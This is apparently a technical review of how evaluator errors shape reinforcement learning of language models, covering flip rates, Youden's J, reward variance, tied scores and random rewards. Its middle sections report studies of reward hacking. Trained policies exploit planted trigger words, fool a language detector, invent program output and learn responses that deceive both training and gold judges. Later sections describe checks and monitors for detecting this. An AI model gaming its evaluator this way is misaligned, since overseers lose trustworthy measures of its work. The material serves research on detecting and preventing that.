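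Plesner and colleagues show that clipping also breaks the exact scaling by J. Once a response's probability has moved outside the clipping range, correct and reversed updates no longer average to a shorter correct update, because the average also includes a term that pulls the probability back towards the range. Rad and colleagues find that clipping has no effect to first order when steps are small, so the two results agree in that case and diverge when the trainer reuses a batch for many updates.

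These explanations do not account for every result. In the same set-up, flip rates of 0.3 and 0.4 lowered Qwen3-4B's score on harder mathematics problems by 27 points and Llama-3.2-3B's by only 0.2. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues saw Llama-3.1-8B collapse when they flipped the rewards of 30 per cent of questions, where J is 0.4 and theory predicts slow learning. Gupta and Joshi also report that random errors mostly delayed learning in runs by Egashira and colleagues, but that OLMo ended lower when the evaluator rejected half of its right answers. The equation for q assumes that each prompt has its own parameter and unlimited responses, whereas a real model shares its parameters across prompts and learns from small, noisy groups of responses. A positive J is therefore better read as a condition for learning than as a guarantee of the final result.

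### When the flip rates differ between prompts

If each prompt x has its own flip rates, its gradient is multiplied by J(x). Each prompt's gradient keeps its direction where J(x) is positive, but unequal factors can change the direction of the sum over prompts, as any per-prompt scaling can. On prompts where J(x) is negative, the gradient reverses and training makes the policy worse, even if the average J(x) over all prompts is well above zero.

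The factor J(x) is likely to be smallest on hard prompts. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 49 per cent of right responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 per cent on the easiest. If its FPR were 10 per cent throughout, J would be 0.41 on the hardest problems and 0.89 on the easiest. Correcting with one global pair of error rates applies the same multiplier to every prompt, so the imbalance remains. Dividing by each prompt's own J(x) would remove it. El Mansouri and colleagues' theory allows for this, but their experiments use global rates.

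Pooling labels from many prompts can also make a useless evaluator look good. Suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of responses to easy prompts and 10 per cent of responses to hard ones, whether or not they are right. J(x) is zero on every prompt, so the policy can learn nothing from the judge. But if the two kinds of prompt are equally common, and the policy solves the easy ones 90 per cent of the time and the hard ones 10 per cent of the time, most right responses are answers to easy prompts. The judge then accepts 82 per cent of right responses and 18 per cent of wrong ones, which gives a pooled J of 0.64. A trainer avoids this by comparing right and wrong responses to the same prompts, or by spoiling solutions at random, which makes wrong answers equally common on easy and hard prompts.

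A policy can still improve when rewards are wrong on some prompts, if the prompts teach similar things. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40 per cent of questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent with clean rewards. The flipped questions cancelled part of what the model learned from the others, but enough remained for it to improve.

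Wrong answer keys are harder to average out. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that earlier studies found robustness because many of their supposedly wrong labels were correct. Its own noisy labels are wrong answers that the model had produced, after removing any that turned out to be correct. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy over five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the labels were wrong in this way and by 9.8 points when all of them were. One of Cai and colleagues' corrections failed on these labels even when it used the true flip rates, and adaptive clipping and dynamic sampling did no better than plain GRPO.

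When the answer key for a problem is wrong, the checker rejects every right answer, so the false negative rate is 1 and J(x) equals minus the false positive rate. If 30 per cent of the policy's wrong answers match the key, J(x) is −0.3. The checker's mistakes also depend on what the response contains, because it always accepts the wrong answer that matches the key and rejects the others. The policy can therefore learn to produce that answer.

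## Finding mistakes that the policy can learn to exploit

A wrong answer key is one example of a mistake that the policy can learn to exploit. Mistakes can also depend on a feature of the response, such as a phrase, format or style, that the policy can learn to produce more often. As it does, the evaluator's error rates change, so J measured at the start of training may be a poor predictor of the final result.

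### How an exploitable mistake spreads

Suppose an evaluator is right about every response, except that it adds a points to any response with a certain feature. If a share p of the policy's responses have the feature, the average error is ap, and the bias is its gradient:

b = ∇E[ e(y) ] = a ∇p.

When a is positive, this is the direction that makes the feature more common. If a single parameter z controls the feature through the logistic function, ∇p is p(1 − p), so the pull on z is

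p · a(1 − p).

The pull toward the feature is its frequency p times its undeserved advantage, which is the bonus a minus the average bonus ap that the baseline removes. While the feature is rare, doubling its frequency nearly doubles the pull, so each step makes the next one stronger. The pull is greatest when half the responses have the feature.

Responses with the feature may also differ from the others in true reward. The total pull on z is p(m₁ − m̄), where m₁ is the evaluator's average score for responses with the feature and m̄ is its average for all responses. The feature becomes more common whenever m₁ is above m̄, whether or not the responses with it also have above-average true reward.

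This kind of growth is easy to miss because the feature stays rare for most of it. If the score gap between responses with and without the feature stays constant, the share of responses with the feature, p, grows at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². A feature that grows from 1 to 50 per cent of responses takes 48 per cent of that time to reach 2 per cent, and 88 per cent of it to reach 10 per cent. A feature that starts at 0.5 per cent takes about twice as long to reach 50 per cent.

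False negatives, by contrast, become rarer as training goes on, because the policy learns to avoid features that the evaluator wrongly marks down.

### A judge that is right 97 per cent of the time

Take a hard problem that the policy answers correctly 1 per cent of the time. Another 3 per cent of its responses are wrong but have a feature that makes the judge accept them. The judge rejects the remaining 96 per cent, which are also wrong, and never rejects a right answer. It is therefore 97 per cent accurate, with a J of 0.97. Give each of the three kinds of response its own softmax parameter, and train on the judge's verdicts with exact gradients and small steps:

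| Point in the run | Right | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Judge's accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0% | 3.0% | 96.0% | 97% | 0.97 |
| Best true reward | 4.5% | 52.5% | 43.0% | 48% | 0.45 |
| Later | 1.4% | 96.7% | 1.9% | 3% | 0.02 |

The policy improves at first because both kinds of accepted response displace the rejected ones, so a test of the gradient's direction with trusted labels would pass at this stage. The true reward peaks when the judge accepts 57 per cent of responses, then falls most of the way back to its starting value. J stays positive throughout, which would be enough for learning if the mistakes were random.

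The starting frequencies determine the outcome here. If 3 per cent of the initial responses were right and 1 per cent were wrongly accepted, training with the same judge would produce a policy that was right 97 per cent of the time by the later point.

### Planted mistakes in arithmetic

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such mistakes by adding them to an exact answer checker. They trained two policies, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. Training lasted 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 problems per step. The original checker provided the true reward throughout. The table gives the percentage of new problems that each policy solved after training. Before training, Qwen solved 20.6 per cent and OLMo 16.2 per cent at the sampling temperature used in training.

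| Planted mistake | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| none | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| accepts any response with a certain polite word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| accepts any response with a certain coding word | 0.6 | 2.0 |

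They call the three outcomes delay, plateau and collapse. Random mistakes and the format mistake mostly caused delay, in which the policy learns more slowly but ends near the clean result. OLMo's 13-point loss with random rejections is large for a delay, at least over 500 steps.

By about step 50, the tolerant checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy wrote. Rewards were then equal within almost every group, so training plateaued. The plateaus may also reflect less learning than they seem to, because untrained Qwen already solved 53.3 per cent of the problems at a lower sampling temperature.

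The two words led to different results because policies that learned the polite word opened with it and still worked through the sum, while those that learned the coding word wrote something resembling a program and made up its output.

Neither J nor the overall error rate predicted these outcomes. A policy could collapse completely even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start, so J was close to 1. In another test, the checker rejected every right answer written in English, so J began near zero, yet both policies recovered. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector. Halving the tolerant checker's range, so that it accepted only answers that were too high or only ones that were too low, made it accept strictly fewer wrong answers, but the policies ended up worse, especially OLMo. A one-sided range probably teaches the policy to overestimate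 or underestimate.

To find out what did matter, Egashira and colleagues ran the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, one OLMo run per phrase. They recorded how often the untrained policy used each phrase and the phrase's conditional advantage, meaning the average true advantage of the responses that contain it. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while rare ones did little harm. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau. One phrase with a conditional advantage of −0.14 appeared in 5.9 per cent of the untrained policy's responses, and its run ended with a true reward of 0.89. Another had nearly the same conditional advantage, −0.13, but appeared in 12.8 per cent of responses, and its run ended with a true reward of 0.02.

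Gupta and Joshi summarise this by saying that harm follows the product of frequency and conditional advantage. The experiment tested the two factors separately, not their product. Conditional advantage indicates how much harm a feature will do if it spreads. It differs from the bias formula's undeserved advantage, which helps determine whether the feature spreads.

A rare feature can become a disadvantage because m̄ rises as the policy gets better at the task. When the checker accepted the coding word only half the time, the policies did not exploit it and learned almost as well as with a clean checker. Once ordinary responses pass more than half the time, a feature that passes half the time lowers a response's chance of passing. When the checker accepted the word 80 per cent of the time, learning was much slower but did not fully collapse.

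Occasional use of the exact checker has a similar effect on average rewards. When one training step in ten used it, wrong responses containing the coding word still passed 90 per cent of the time, and training collapsed only a little more slowly. When every second step used it, they passed half the time and training did not collapse. For the mistakes that had caused plateaus, using the exact checker one step in ten was enough for the policies to keep improving after a delay. In most of these cases the policies kept producing the trigger but combined it with correct work. The faulty checker then accepted every response, which gave the policies nothing to learn from, so nearly all the useful signal came from the steps that used the exact checker.

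The results held across three random seeds and broadly held for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but they depended on the policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the coding word during training, so the mistake that had ruined the other policies did not harm it.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

A real judge may have many flaws, but a policy usually exploits only one or two. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which ones by measuring each flaw's exposure before training. Exposure is the number of responses per step, multiplied by the share with the feature that triggers the flaw and by the judge's false-positive rate on those responses. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on mathematics against seven judges, using 14 kinds of empty or bogus answer that earlier work had shown to fool judges. The policy almost never wrote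 such answers unprompted, so they first fine-tuned it to write them more often.

The policy learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure, which is the number of wrongly rewarded responses per step. That flaw had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs and the highest frequency in 2. The policy never learned to exploit a flaw with an exposure below 1.92. The time before exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, as the growth formula predicts for a rare feature.

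All 12 cases involved hard problems. At the start, the judges passed 61 to 67 per cent of responses to easy problems, so a wrongly accepted answer got little advantage over the rest of its group. They passed only about 20 per cent on hard problems, where GRPO gave each accepted answer about 2.6 times the advantage it got on easy ones. Lyu and colleagues also tried a score proportional to p(m₁ − m̄), divided by the standard deviation of the verdicts. This is the pull derived above with GRPO's normalisation, and it separated exploited from unexploited flaws slightly better than exposure did.

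Higher accuracy did not make the judge safer. A judge with 97.9 per cent accuracy led to exploitation in all three runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with 93.3 per cent accuracy, led to exploitation in only one. Fixing one flaw may also only expose another. When the researchers blocked the main flaw exploited in an earlier run, the policy began exploiting a different one only 10 to 20 steps later than in that run.

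The main limitation is the fine-tuning. Runs without it showed no exploitation in 300 steps, so the experiments are better evidence of the order in which a policy finds flaws than of how often ordinary training finds any.

A true advantage can also help a flaw spread, because m₁ includes the reward the responses deserve. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a 4-billion-parameter policy an extra 0.5 points whenever a response had a chosen surface feature. In six of eight settings the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started after 68 to 116 steps when the feature appeared about as often in good responses as in bad ones, and after 460 or more when the feature appeared mostly in bad ones. In the other two settings it never exploited the bonus, possibly because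 the feature was too rare. On a medical benchmark, training without a bonus raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the most harmful bonus lowered it to 36.1.

### Judges and rubrics with natural flaws

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judge mistakes without planting any. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and had three frontier models regrade the responses. Every 25 steps, they counted how many of the rubric criteria newly credited by the training judge all three frontier models rejected.

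| Training judge | Medical, wrong new credits | Science, wrong new credits |
|---|---|---|
| weak | from 39% to 65% | from 63% to 75% |
| strong | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the policy was mostly learning to get credit its responses didn't deserve. The training score rose until the end of the run, but the policy's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, such as giving credit for a two-part criterion when the response met only one part, but the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes.

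Using a stronger judge did not correct the rubric's flaws. When the three frontier models used the rubric, they preferred the policy trained with the strong judge on 85.8 per cent of medical prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4 per cent. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight rewarded a response for including something, and little penalised errors or padding. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. Like a judge's bias, the rubric's error depends on the response, because the policy can always include more.

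*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same disagreement in clinical consultation. Two judges from different model families saw the answers without a rubric, and both preferred the untrained model, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. But both judges preferred the trained policy in dialogue and writing, and they disagreed with each other in science.

Some evaluators have consistent flaws that policies do not exploit. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which incomplete unit tests inflated the training score by 8.4 points. Held-out accuracy hardly changed, and wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps. They conclude that whether a policy can find and reproduce a mistake matters more than how often the evaluator makes it. However, most of the evidence comes from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy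 used a Qwen model. They note that no general theory yet covers exploitable mistakes under GRPO.

### Over-optimisation, and a trusted judge that fails

Researchers had seen over-optimisation in reward models before they studied it in judges. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton published scaling laws for reward model over-optimisation, using a gold model to track true quality.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated this design with gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. The gold judge supplied the labels for training smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, which were then used to train three different policies. When a smaller judge gave scores without reasoning first, the policy eventually received high scores from that judge while its score from the gold judge fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they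 nor a KL penalty prevented it.

When the judges had learned to reason from the gold judge's reasoning, both scores rose together and the policies seemed successful. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters had learned a kind of response that did not do what the user asked but fooled the training judge, the gold judge and the judge of a public benchmark. On that benchmark's creative-writing section, the policy beat the reference model about 90 per cent of the time. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target the pattern, without success.

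Measuring agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set had done little to reveal the problem in advance. The best judge without reasoning scored 87.8, and the smaller reasoning judge used to train the Llama policy scored 85.9.

### When a step towards the goal earns a reward

A policy can exploit a feature that the designer has good reason to like. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study rewards that give some credit for useful steps as well as for the final goal. Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a reward of M once and returns it to the ordinary state.

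Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on earns an average true reward of 0.97 per step. Suppose the evaluator gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal. Under the evaluator's scores, always moving on earns an average of 1.03 per step and staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The policy that scores highest therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

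Their theorem covers an evaluator whose reward is a mixture of the true reward and the value of each state, meaning the future reward expected from it. For any fixed share of value in the mixture, however small, the best policy for that mixture earns −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The failure requires a goal that the agent cannot reach often and a useful but penalized step that it can repeat. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because it adds no reward for staying in the same state.

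Preference data can produce such a mixture. If annotators prefer a step because of where it leads, and the reward model treats their choice as a judgement of the step itself, the model learns value as though it were reward. In one video game, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung. Handwritten rewards have failed in the same way since at least 1998, when an agent rewarded for cycling towards a target learned to circle it. The theorem shows how bad a small confusion can be, but it doesn't establish how often such confusion does harm, because it assumes policies that optimise perfectly in a task built to show the effect.

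### Checks to run during training

Trainers need to measure the evaluator's error rates repeatedly on the current policy's own outputs. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting them at least at the start and end of training. They cite a verifier whose rate of correctly rejecting wrong answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model it was checking became stronger. A frozen evaluator can therefore become much less accurate as the policy changes, as happens with a stale reward model.

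False positives and false negatives need to be counted separately because a policy tends to learn to avoid the false negatives and produce the false positives. Trainers can find false positives efficiently by checking only responses that the evaluator accepted. With the 97 per cent accurate judge in the example, 100 random responses contain about 3 mistakes, while 100 accepted responses contain about 75. Trainers can then group the mistakes by shared feature to find each feature's frequency and false-positive rate, and from these its exposure. Hard prompts deserve the most attention because wrongly accepted responses gain the most on them.

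Comparing the training score with a more trusted score shows whether the policy is exploiting the evaluator's mistakes. The gap between the two scores is the evaluator's average error on the policy's responses. A constant gap is harmless, however wide it is. A growing gap means that the policy is moving towards the evaluator's mistakes, and once the gap grows faster than the training score, the true reward is falling. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a routine in which, every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses to prompts unlike those used in training. The trainer tracks both scores, the gap, and the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met.

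This check fails if the trusted judge shares the training judge's weaknesses. In the clinical study, a judge from the same model family as the training judge understated the damage. A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests, because their errors are correlated. Gupta and Joshi report one estimate that nine frontier judges were worth about two independent votes. Part of the trusted score should therefore come from human readers, who should compare some responses with the untrained model's without using a rubric. A sudden jump in scores is a good reason to read more responses, since the gold scores of the policies that exploited gpt-oss-120b's mistakes rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped.

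Two signals that require fewer resources can supplement these checks. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to the same answers fell without the rubric. This drop shrinks while the policy is learning what the rubric requires. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of when the frontier models' scores peaked, while the weak judge's score never indicated when to stop. Wang and colleagues gave a language-model agent the training logs without any trusted scores and let it compare early outputs with late ones. The best version detected exploitation in all six affected runs, usually close to when it began. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of them.

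## Choosing an evaluator that also makes learning fast

Even when an evaluator has no exploitable mistakes and moves the policy in the right direction at every step, the policy can end its training budget almost where it started. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this problem to low reward variance. Reward variance is the variance of an evaluator's scores across the policy's own responses to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn independently from the policy, so it depends on how far apart the scores are, whereas ranking accuracy depends only on their order.

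### Why low reward variance slows training

Subtracting the evaluator's average score f̄ leaves the policy gradient unchanged, so

ĝ = E[ s(y) (f(y) − f̄) ].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the gradient's length:

‖ĝ‖ ≤ √(E‖s(y)‖²) · √(Var f(y)).

If the scores barely differ, the expected score is almost flat as a function of the policy's parameters, so its gradient is small. Razin and colleagues prove that the gradient also doesn't grow quickly, because the higher derivatives shrink along with it. The time the policy needs to gain a fixed amount of reward is at least proportional to the average reward variance raised to the power −1/3. This bound applies to gains in the true reward as well as in the evaluator's scores.

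Take a prompt with one right response and one wrong one. A single parameter sets the probability p of the right response through the logistic function, and the evaluator scores the right response higher by d. With learning rate η and small steps,

dp/dt = η d p²(1 − p)².

At a learning rate of 0.1, going from 50 to 90 per cent correct takes about 133 steps when the gap d is 1 and about 1,330 when it is 0.1, though both evaluators are 100 per cent accurate. Shrinking the gap tenfold cuts the reward variance a hundredfold and makes learning ten times slower. For the same drop in variance, the general bound guarantees only that learning slows by a factor of at least 4.6.

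A learning rate ten times as large would fix this example, but not a run in which the scores are close together on some prompts and far apart on others, because all prompts share one learning rate. Rescaling an evaluator's scores over a whole dataset has the same limitation, and responses that the policy rarely writes may take up much of the rescaled range. Under a KL penalty, a smaller gap between scores also lowers the success rate the policy converges to, just as a smaller J does.

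### An accurate reward model can be the slower one

Reward variance and accuracy are separate properties, and Razin and colleagues use this to prove that, for any starting policy, training with some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a given amount, while training with some nearly always wrong one raises it quickly. The accurate model gives almost the same score to all the likely responses. The inaccurate model gives one good response a much higher score than the rest and ranks nearly everything else wrongly. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy can be as low as 0.2 per cent. Training time with the inaccurate model is at most proportional to one over the good response's starting probability, so training is only guaranteed to be fast if that response isn't too rare.

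The proof covers policies that have a separate parameter for every response and are trained on exact gradients. It doesn't imply that accurate reward models generally make training slow, since at almost any level of accuracy some reward models work well and others don't. If a developer uses the reward model only to pick the best of several finished responses, reward variance doesn't matter and a perfectly accurate model is always best.

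To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters for six epochs against seven evaluators. A strong reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. Five of the evaluators were reward models trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. The other two were the true reward itself and a version of it with the scores squeezed together. The researchers put all the scores on a common scale.

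| Evaluator | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| squeezed true reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| true reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed true reward produced much slower progress than training on the less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward directly. But with longer training on a learned model, the true reward levelled off sooner, and it could fall as the policy exploited the model's mistakes.

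After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy, averaged over both kinds of response, had a correlation of −0.40. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures cover only the six reward models, not the run on the true reward, and one of the models was built to be accurate but make learning slow. Razin and colleagues note that the sign of the correlation with accuracy depends on which reward models a study includes.

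A reward model needs accuracy as well as high reward variance. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but because it was inaccurate, it did not produce the largest rise in true reward. The best reward model also differed between policies, as the theory predicts, because a reward model that gives clearly different scores to one policy's usual responses may give nearly equal scores to another's. A public leaderboard that ranks reward models without reference to a policy is therefore not enough to decide which one to use.

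### Harmful, harmless and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues study which responses gain probability during training. They first consider a softmax policy in which every response has its own parameter, called its logit. Under exact gradients, the logit of response y changes at the rate

π(y) (f(y) − f̄),

which is the response's probability times its advantage under the evaluator.

Two kinds of error are usually harmless. If a response's score is below the policy's starting average, its advantage is negative throughout the run, because the average score never falls. How far the evaluator underrates it then matters little, unless it is the best response. Errors on responses that the policy hardly ever writes are also harmless for a time, because the low probability scales down their effect. But the starting probability below which such errors are provably harmless shrinks exponentially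 with the length of the run, by a factor of at least 22,000 per unit of time when the response features have length 1. In a long run, the policy can therefore still learn to exploit an error on a rare response.

The familiar harmful error is scoring a bad response above the best one. Shang and colleagues add a less obvious case, in which a bad response gets a middling score. The evaluator still ranks the best response first, so the policy has no error to exploit in the long run, but it can spend a long time producing the bad response because that response was more common at the start.

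The reverse error, scoring a mediocre response too low, can speed up training when that response is much more common than the best one. In the paper's example, the true rewards are 1 for the best response, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the rest. A policy trained on these rewards first concentrates on the mediocre response and stalls, but if the evaluator gives that response −1, the policy moves directly to the best one.

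To calculate the size of the effect, suppose the policy chooses among three responses and starts by writing the best one 2 per cent of the time, the mediocre one 20 per cent and the bad one 78 per cent. The results below come from solving the equations numerically, with time measured as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

| Time | Best response, true rewards | Average true reward | Best response, mediocre one scored −1 | Average true reward |
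|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | −0.60 | 2% | −0.60 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 0.73 | 5% | −0.45 |
| 22 | 0.8% | 0.77 | 90% | 0.88 |
| 600 | 0.3% | 0.80 | nearly 100% | 1.00 |

When the policy is trained on the true rewards, the best response does not reach 50 per cent until about time 2,100. With the false score, it gets there before time 18. But the table also shows that at time 10 the policy trained on the true rewards is far better. The false score therefore helps only if the run is long enough and the difference between 0.8 and 1 matters.

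### Why the exact gradient can be the slower path

The exact gradient is the steepest direction for the next small step, but following it may make later steps less effective. At the start of the example, the best response has an advantage of 1.6 and the mediocre one 1.4. Multiplying these by the responses' probabilities gives logit gradients of 0.03 and 0.28, so the mediocre response's logit rises almost nine times as fast. As the mediocre response becomes dominant, the average reward approaches 0.8 and the best response's advantage falls toward 0.2. The best response is also rarer by then, so its logit gradient is close to zero.

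None of the three standards for a right direction detects this, because each applies to a single step and not to where a sequence of steps leads. The true gradient meets all three at every step of the slow run.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. If the best response starts with probability π, the policy takes time of at least order π^(−14/13) to escape the mediocre response, while the run with the false score needs at most order 1/π. The policy may not stall if the best and mediocre responses share features, because making one more likely also makes the other more likely. If their features point in opposite directions, the stall is longer and the policy may never reach the best response.

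The natural gradient would not stall in this way. It changes each logit in proportion to the advantage alone, so no matter how rare the best response is, it gains on the mediocre one at every step. Razin and colleagues consider this method impractical for large language models because it requires inverting a very large matrix.

The theory covers one prompt, a linear softmax policy and exact gradients. A language model shares parameters across prompts, so training on other prompts may help it get past a stall on one. Sampling could make a stall worse. If the best response has a probability of 0.3 per cent, only about 2 per cent of eight-response groups contain it, and the rest give no direct evidence of it. Controlled runs with sampled gradients showed similar stalls.

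### A measure of accuracy that discounts harmless errors

If some ranking errors are harmless, a measure that ignores them should predict training results better. Each test example has a preferred response and one or more rejected ones, and ordinary accuracy counts the example as correct if the preferred response scores highest. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware version that also counts it as correct if every rejected response scores below the policy's average score on that prompt, since training shouldn't make those responses more likely. Estimating this average requires sampling some responses from the policy, which takes little compute compared with a training run.

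The researchers trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models each. They ran each pairing three times and used another reward model as the true reward. The harm-aware measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and using it to choose a reward model usually sacrificed less of the possible gain. Weighting the examples by how likely the policy was to write their responses did not consistently help.

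Even so, every correlation was below 0.4, and some were negative, so they are too weak to choose between two reward models on this evidence alone. The measure can also overrate evaluators. It gives a perfect score to any evaluator that scores every labelled response below the policy's average, even one that scores the best response lowest.

### When to give partial credit

Partial credit introduces mediocre responses, which earn some of the reward but not all of it. Shang and colleagues added two constraints to each prompt for Qwen3-1.7B, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a full point only if the response met both.

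When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When it met them about equally often, both rewards tended to work. But in some runs with very unequal starting rates, the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit and failed to learn them with the all-or-nothing reward.

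That last result probably arose because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every response scores zero. If the policy meets both constraints 1 per cent of the time, the all-or-nothing reward gives zero to every response in 92 per cent of groups of eight. A trainer therefore has to weigh the risk that partial credit leaves the policy stalled on half-right responses against the risk of having too few successes to learn from. The first thing to measure is the policy's starting success rate, because partial credit adds little if most groups already contain a full success.

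### Tied scores from a judge

Judges often give several responses the same score, especially when they return a yes or no on each criterion. Two tied responses may differ in quality, but comparing them contributes nothing to the update. If every response in the group has the same score, every advantage is zero.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures both problems. The tie rate is the average share of a group's response pairs that have equal rewards, and the uniform-group rate is the share of groups in which all rewards are equal. A group with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0 has ties in 15 of its 28 pairs, or 54 per cent, but isn't uniform.

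In one experiment, two policies with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters were trained on medical and scientific questions, using a judge that gave either true-or-false verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10. Compared with the verdicts, ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings and the uniform-group rate in seven. Ratings led to a higher test score in 10 of 16 comparisons, but the benefit depended on the judge. They did better in seven of eight comparisons with gpt-oss-20b and in three of eight with the weaker Qwen2.5-3B.

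With gpt-oss-20b, ratings did better than true-or-false verdicts, even though the ratings agreed less with the verdicts of three stronger models in all four settings. The theory of reward variance predicts this pattern, but the result is weak evidence for the theory. Most of the gains were 1 to 2 points or less, and the two accuracy figures are not fully comparable because only ratings get partial credit for being close.

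Asking the judge about all criteria in one call takes less compute than making one call per criterion, but it can produce many more ties. When Qwen2.5-3B judged science answers, batching the criteria raised the tie rate for one policy from 26 to 64 per cent and the uniform-group rate from 3 to 34 per cent. The policy's scores on the two science tests fell by 1 and 2 points. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, batching changed the rates much less.

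In another comparison, tie rates were a poor predictor of test scores. When gpt-oss-20b gave verdicts on medical answers without a written critique, the tie rate for the larger policy rose from 35 to 69 per cent and the share of uniform groups rose from 6 to 39 per cent, but test scores changed by no more than 0.2 points. The non-uniform groups may still have supplied enough signal, because GRPO standardises each group's rewards and the optimiser adapts to the overall size of the gradient. The tie rates also come from only the first 80 steps of a single run.

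An evaluator can have a low tie rate without providing any useful information. Adding a random number to every score removes all ties, and GRPO then turns the random differences into full-sized updates. Finer scores help only if the extra differences reflect quality. A trainer can check this by taking pairs of responses that tie under true-or-false verdicts and testing whether the finer scores order them as a trusted judge would.

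Accuracy is still worth measuring as a first filter. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81 per cent accurate made a policy worse, while those that were at least 92 per cent accurate improved it. But they also cite a checklist judge that produced better policies than specialised reward models despite being less accurate on a benchmark.

### Gains from random rewards

The most direct test of an evaluator is to train on it and see whether the policy improves, but even this can mislead. Suppose a trainer replaces the evaluator with a coin toss that gives each response a reward of 1 with probability γ. The coin toss rewards right and wrong responses equally often, so Youden's index J is zero and the update has no expected direction.

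Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found in *Spurious Rewards* that GRPO with fair coin tosses as rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, by 21.4 points from 49.4 per cent. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, rewarding only wrong answers by 24.1, and rewarding any response with something in an answer box by 13.8. Setting the probability of reward, γ, at values from 0.001 to 0.7 gave similar gains at different speeds. With γ at zero, every reward was equal and nothing changed, as the theory requires.

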